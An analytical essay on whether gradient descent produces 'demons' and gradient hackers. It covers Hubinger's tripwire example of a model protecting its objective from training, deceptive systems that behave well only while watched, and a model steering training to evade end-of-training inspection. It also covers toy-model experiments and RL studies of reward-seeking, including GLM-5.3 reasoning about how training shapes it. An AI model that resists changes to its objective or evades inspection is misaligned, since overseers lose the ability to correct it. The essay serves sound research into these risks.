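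So far the robot has behaved well only while it had to. That doesn't exploit a flaw in the search, since a perfect search over the training runs would rate the robot just as highly. Gradient hacking does exploit such a flaw. In Hubinger's example, a model checks whether its objective is still the same and fails badly at its task if it isn't. Gradient descent calculates the effect of changing each parameter while the others stay fixed. With the check in place, any change to the objective appears to raise the loss, which creates a ridge in the loss landscape that keeps the objective as it is. Removing the check and the objective together might lower the loss, but gradient descent doesn't calculate the effect of changing both at once.

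Such a model exploits the same weakness as the walls in Wentworth's fable. If protecting its objective also gives it time to improve the protection, it is a demon in the full sense, though the improvement comes from planning rather than selection among bumps. But a demon doesn't need to plan or know anything about training. Holly Elmore's *Genes did misalignment first* (2025) similarly distinguishes an agent that rediscovers gradient hacking for itself from circuits that just resist being rewritten.

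One can also lead to the other. Hubinger worried about a model that knows its developers will inspect it for deceptive reasoning only once, at the end of training. It might steer gradient descent towards a successor that does the same harm from fixed habit, without any deceptive reasoning. He recommended inspecting models throughout training, which might catch the deceptive reasoning before it disappears but would miss a pattern that never involved any.

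### From a stalled search to a harmful system

The ball in the fable ends up moving slowly along a nearly flat path. The equivalent in machine learning is a network that has stopped improving, which wastes money but isn't dangerous. Much more has to be true before a demon leads to a capable system with harmful aims.

First, a dangerous demon would have to steer training without ruining it. Developers tend to discard a model that does its task badly, so the demon would have to reduce performance only slightly, or at least leave the model good enough to use. Walls that nearly stop the descent don't meet this condition.

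An inner alignment problem also requires a system with aims. Either the demon becomes a system that plans, or it steers training towards one. A commenter on Wentworth's original post pointed out that the fable seems to describe demons getting smarter through competition, but that only the managers among his examples fit, and they were intelligent to begin with. Selection among patterns would favour planning only if planning helped the patterns keep control of the search, and Wentworth doesn't argue that it would during network training.

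Asya suggested that a demon could cause harm without any planning. A demon pushes in a direction that the objective doesn't measure, which could be bad unless the objective captures everything people want. For example, if the loss measures only whether an assistant's answers are correct, a pattern could make the answers crueller without raising the loss. That would be a defect, but answering cruelly is very different from pursuing cruelty as a goal.

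The aims must then extend beyond training and conflict with what people want, and the developers must fail to stop the system. Hubinger and colleagues argue for these later steps. They are particularly concerned about mesa-optimizers whose objectives and search methods carry over to the real world. They also count deception among the most dangerous risks, because a deceptive system would probably behave well only as long as it had to. They cite Paul Christiano's scenario in which society depends on many deceptive systems, and a war or natural disaster sets off so many failures at once that people can't recover. They describe their analysis as speculative.

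All of this concerns mesa-optimizers that training selected for good performance. It explains why a demon with aims would be dangerous, but not how an accidental pattern would acquire aims. Gradient hacking doesn't explain this either, because a gradient hacker already has aims and exploits the search to protect them. Life is the clearest case in which selection among unplanned patterns eventually produced planners, and that took billions of years.

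## Whether gradient descent produces demons

*Tessellating Hills* gives the kind of mathematical description that Wentworth lacked. DaemonicSigil defined a surface simple enough to understand completely, ran gradient descent on it, and found that hills that grew along the search's path eventually stopped the search.

### A surface with a loop in it

The function to lower is

L = −x₀ + ε · (x₁ · splotch₁(x) + … + x₁₆ · splotch₁₆(x))

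The first term is an endless ramp that lowers the loss by 1 whenever x₀ rises by 1. Each "splotch" is a fixed pattern of hills, made by summing five random waves, that repeats every 2π along every axis. The small number ε, 0.0025 in the published run, keeps the hills low at first.

The loop comes from the multipliers. The seventh pattern vanishes at x₇ = 0, and its hills are ten times as tall at x₇ = 60 as at x₇ = 6. (For negative x₇ the pattern turns upside down but grows in the same way.) A ball rolling along x₀ keeps crossing hills, and ridges at an angle to its path push it sideways. Most of these pushes cancel out, but if the seventh pattern tends to push the ball towards larger x₇, the pattern gets taller and pushes harder, which makes it taller still. Patterns can also strengthen one another, for example if the seventh pushes the ball along x₃ and the third pushes it along x₇.

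DaemonicSigil started with every coordinate at zero and ran 5,000 steps. Each step moved the ball a fixed distance of 0.2 downhill, plus random noise of about the same length. Until about step 2,500, x₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns took over and grew rapidly, slowing after step 3,500. From about step 4,000, the ball sat in a local valley, although the endless ramp was still there.

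Noise alone can't explain the middle phase. With these settings, the hills' sideways slope typically matches the ramp's slope along x₀ once the ball is about 32 units from the x₀ axis. Random wandering would take about 27,000 steps to carry the ball that far, but the run stalled after 4,000. So the loop does seem to work, but it is less clear that it works by selection, or that anything like it happens in a real network.

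### Doubts about the toy model

A commenter pointed out that the strengthening was "baked in", and asked why a natural search problem would have directions that strengthen particular patterns. Perhaps the patterns are clever enough to find such directions, or a pattern and a direction match by chance. DaemonicSigil agreed that the model was "pretty contrived" and said it revealed little about how common demons are.

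Another reader reran the code with a single side coordinate, which left one pattern with nothing to compete against, and the search still stalled. DaemonicSigil worried that selection might not be involved, but felt reassured after trying other random surfaces and finding some without a stall. Someone disagreed in a reply, noting that the ridges on the surface DaemonicSigil had cited happened to lie exactly at right angles to x₀, and that even there progress slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps. Perhaps the ball just gets caught on the first slanted ridge it meets.

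Surfaces without a stall show only that some patterns trap the ball and others don't, so the reply is right that they don't show selection. But the one-coordinate run is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it used an ε of 0.1, forty times the original. Its hills become comparable to the ramp only about 3 units from the axis, and noise alone gets the ball there in about 500 steps, so the run could have stalled without any loop.

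The fixed step length can also slow progress along x₀. Suppose the slope is 10 across a valley and 1 along x₀. Ordinary gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope, so the steep sides wouldn't reduce its progress along x₀. With a fixed length of 0.2, each step moves only about 0.02 along x₀. A commenter suspected that this explained the stall. Someone replied that the hills also vary along x₀, so they can cancel the ramp's slope and form a real valley. Both effects are possible, and the published charts come from one run.

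The most important open question for real networks is whether demons form in high dimensions, because a search with many parameters usually has some way down. Ulisse Mini later reran the experiment with 1,000 side coordinates and 10,000 steps, and thought the search appeared to be heading for a minimum. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, read the same run as weak evidence that more dimensions make demons less likely. The run doesn't support either reading well. If ε stayed at 0.0025, the combined hills were as steep as the ramp only 4 units from the axis, a distance that noise alone covers in about 400 steps. After that, most of each fixed-length step would go sideways. Mini wasn't sure whether the other settings needed changing, but they probably did.

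A few control runs would settle most of this:

- Hold the multipliers at their values from step 2,500. The hills remain but can't grow, so if the ball keeps rolling, the stall depended on the loop.
- Run the same surface many times with different noise. If the same patterns nearly always win, and they are also the ones that grow fastest on their own, selection is at work. If the winner depends on which ridge the ball meets first, it isn't.
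- Take steps in proportion to the slope.
- Repeat the 1,000-coordinate run with ε about eight times smaller, so that the hills start out as faint as in the original.

Nobody in the comments reports having done any of these.

### Why gradient descent is hard to exploit

Neural networks have a counterpart to part of the toy model. A weight multiplies the output of each unit, much as x₇ multiplies its hills, so a larger weight gives that unit more influence and gives the parameters that feed it larger gradients. But in training, such growth usually accompanies useful learning, and to be a demon it would also have to keep training from reaching a better solution.

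Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that gradient descent would destroy almost any demon. He was writing about gradient hacking in networks that learn from fixed, independently drawn examples, but most of his argument applies equally to circuits that don't plan. He had tried to build toy gradient hackers by hand and failed, though he acknowledged that he might not have been creative enough.

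Suppose a circuit H makes another part of the network, X, produce wrong outputs. Gradient descent calculates how every parameter affects the loss and changes them all at once. It disrupts H's internal workings and its inputs, weakens the connection from H to X, makes X less sensitive to H, and reduces X's effect on the final answer. H can't shield any part of itself from these changes. H also can't survive by raising the loss now and lowering it later, because the gradient is only the slope of the loss at the current parameters.

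Millidge contrasts gradient descent with searches that accept any improvement, not just the steepest one. Genetic algorithms are one example, and he says a physical system that increases its entropy is another. The slack in such searches can let a harmful part survive. This weakens Wentworth's case, because his two natural examples, metabolism and greedy genes, both come from these more exploitable searches.

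Millidge also thinks tripwires would fail, including Hubinger's example of a model that performs terribly if its objective changes. On a smooth loss surface, if a tiny increase in a parameter raises the loss, a tiny decrease must lower it. A tripwire therefore can't produce a slope that opposes change in both directions, and can at best make the slope zero. By late 2022, Hubinger no longer endorsed his example.

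A zero slope may still protect something for a long time, though. Suppose the loss is ½kθ² − 0.1θ, where θ is how far the objective has moved and k is the strength of the tripwire. Without the tripwire, the loss would fall as θ rises, but the tripwire makes θ settle at 0.1/k, which is close to zero if k is large. Gradient descent does weaken the tripwire, as Millidge would expect, but the slope with respect to k is only 0.005/k². If each step is a hundredth of the slope, a tripwire with k = 1 lasts about 7,000 steps, and one with k = 10 lasts nearly 7 million.

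Millidge allows for this sort of case. He accepts that a gradient hacker in a very flat region could survive an entire training run, and suggests optimizers that take better account of curvature. His other exceptions are:

- gradient clipping, which caps the size of updates, so that very large weights would take many steps to change;
- minibatches, which average the gradient over several examples, so that harm on one example could cancel against a benefit on another;
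- parts of a network that gradients can't pass through.

He thinks developers could spot all of these except the cancelling within minibatches without understanding the network in detail.

The tripwire in the calculation persists but never gets stronger, so there is no feedback loop. The hills in the toy model do get stronger, and Millidge's argument doesn't cover them. His gradient hacker raises the loss, so the gradient points toward removing it. In the toy model, the ball follows the local slope downhill, apart from noise and overshooting, even as the hills come to determine its path. It misses the progress it would have made along the ramp, but no local slope measures that. Millidge therefore has a good case against parasites that make a network worse, but a much weaker one against patterns that only lead training away from something better.

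### Pope's objections

Pope uses demons as an example of how rarely alignment research produces a clear result. He writes that nobody knows how much of a problem they are for deep learning, and that deep learning is famous for escaping local minima when networks have many parameters. He calls DaemonicSigil's surface extremely unnatural.

The point about local minima is a fair objection to the toy model, where the ball ends up stuck. It applies less to Wentworth's fable, where the ball never quite stops, because training could keep lowering a network's loss and still end at a much worse solution than it could have reached.

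Pope also objects that if deep networks develop demons, brains probably do too. Demons might then be an important part of how people form values, and preventing them in AI could be disastrous. A commenter agreed that brains and societies obviously contain such patterns but thought they were more like "cognitive cancer", while conceding that the word "demon" already implies disapproval. Neither offers evidence about how values form. Pope would have preferred the word "attractors", which is more neutral but doesn't distinguish demons from ordinary local minima, which are also attractors.

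### Restarts and simulated annealing

A comment on *Demons in Imperfect Search* suggests that a restart would help, but this depends on the same question as the control runs. If the ball snags on whichever ridge it meets first, a second run with different noise may well go better. If certain patterns dominate because they grow fastest, they will tend to dominate again, and developers would have to change the network, the data or the optimizer. Going back to a checkpoint would then delay the problem without removing its cause.

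On simulated annealing, Wentworth replied that his metabolism example is basically the physical system that inspired the method. Life arose among randomly moving molecules, so random motion alone evidently doesn't prevent demons. The early Earth didn't reduce that randomness on a good schedule, so doing so might still prevent them. But a schedule that suits ridges of fixed height may be far too fast for ridges that keep growing. Neural network training already does something similar to annealing, often starting with larger, noisier steps and ending with smaller ones.

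### Reinforcement learning

Millidge limited his argument to fixed data because a model's outputs then have no effect on what it learns from next. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The changed model then produces the next round of answers, so its outputs affect its later training data. Millidge notes that a gradient hacker in this setting could produce data that strengthens the hacker.

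A habit could hide better options in the same way. Suppose a model uses a superior method in one answer out of a thousand, and training samples eight answers to each question. About 99% of questions then provide no information about that method. If training makes the usual method even more common, the superior one becomes rarer still. The wall here is the model's tendency to use its usual method, and unlike a wall in the fable, it can grow during the search. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics" for one of the ideas it illustrates.

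A commenter on Pope's post accepts that learning of this kind can contain self-reinforcing loops, but argues that they must act through the data, where people can see them. That makes them easier to catch than a flaw in the parameters, though answers that a model has stopped giving are harder to notice.

Recent research has focused on how traits spread during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that this spread follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If a trait can be read off an answer, an update changes the trait's average level by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each answer's probability. For example, if 30% of answers are flattering and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 on average, their share rises to 33%.

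A trait can therefore spread without any reward of its own if it tends to occur in answers that earn reward for another reason. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time, and measured how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. Their estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured changes.

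This is hitchhiking rather than drive. A hitchhiking gene spreads only because it sits near a useful one. The equation alone isn't enough to distinguish the two, because it holds whatever causes the probabilities to change. To find a demon, researchers would have to artificially raise the level of a trait, keep its relation to reward the same, and check whether selection for the trait grows stronger.

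Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis. A simplified case with 100 updates, each of which multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.1, shows why. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, a habit that works in only one is reinforced ten times and its odds grow 2.6-fold, while a strategy that works in all ten is reinforced 100 times and its odds grow almost 14,000-fold.

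A real training run has produced some evidence of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning without safety training. Each version was taught that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect isn't universal.

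None of this work shows a demon. Reward-seeking spreads because it earns reward, and a more thorough search for high reward would find it too, so the flaw is in what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking would become relevant to demons if a reward-seeking model also kept training from discovering better behaviour, but neither experiment tests for that.

A model could also influence its training on purpose. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally reasons without prompting about which behaviour training might reinforce. In their examples, it appears to be protecting goals it thinks its developers share. Such reasoning could be part of gradient hacking, but the examples don't show that it changed the effect of training.

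There appears to be no direct test from 2025 or 2026 of whether training a real network produces demons. A sensible test would use reinforcement learning. Researchers could give a small model several habits that earn equal reward but differ in how strongly they discourage trying alternatives, and include a better strategy among the alternatives. If the habits that most discouraged exploration repeatedly became dominant and kept the model from finding the better strategy, selection would have produced a demon. If the dominant habit instead varied at random between runs, training would merely have got stuck.
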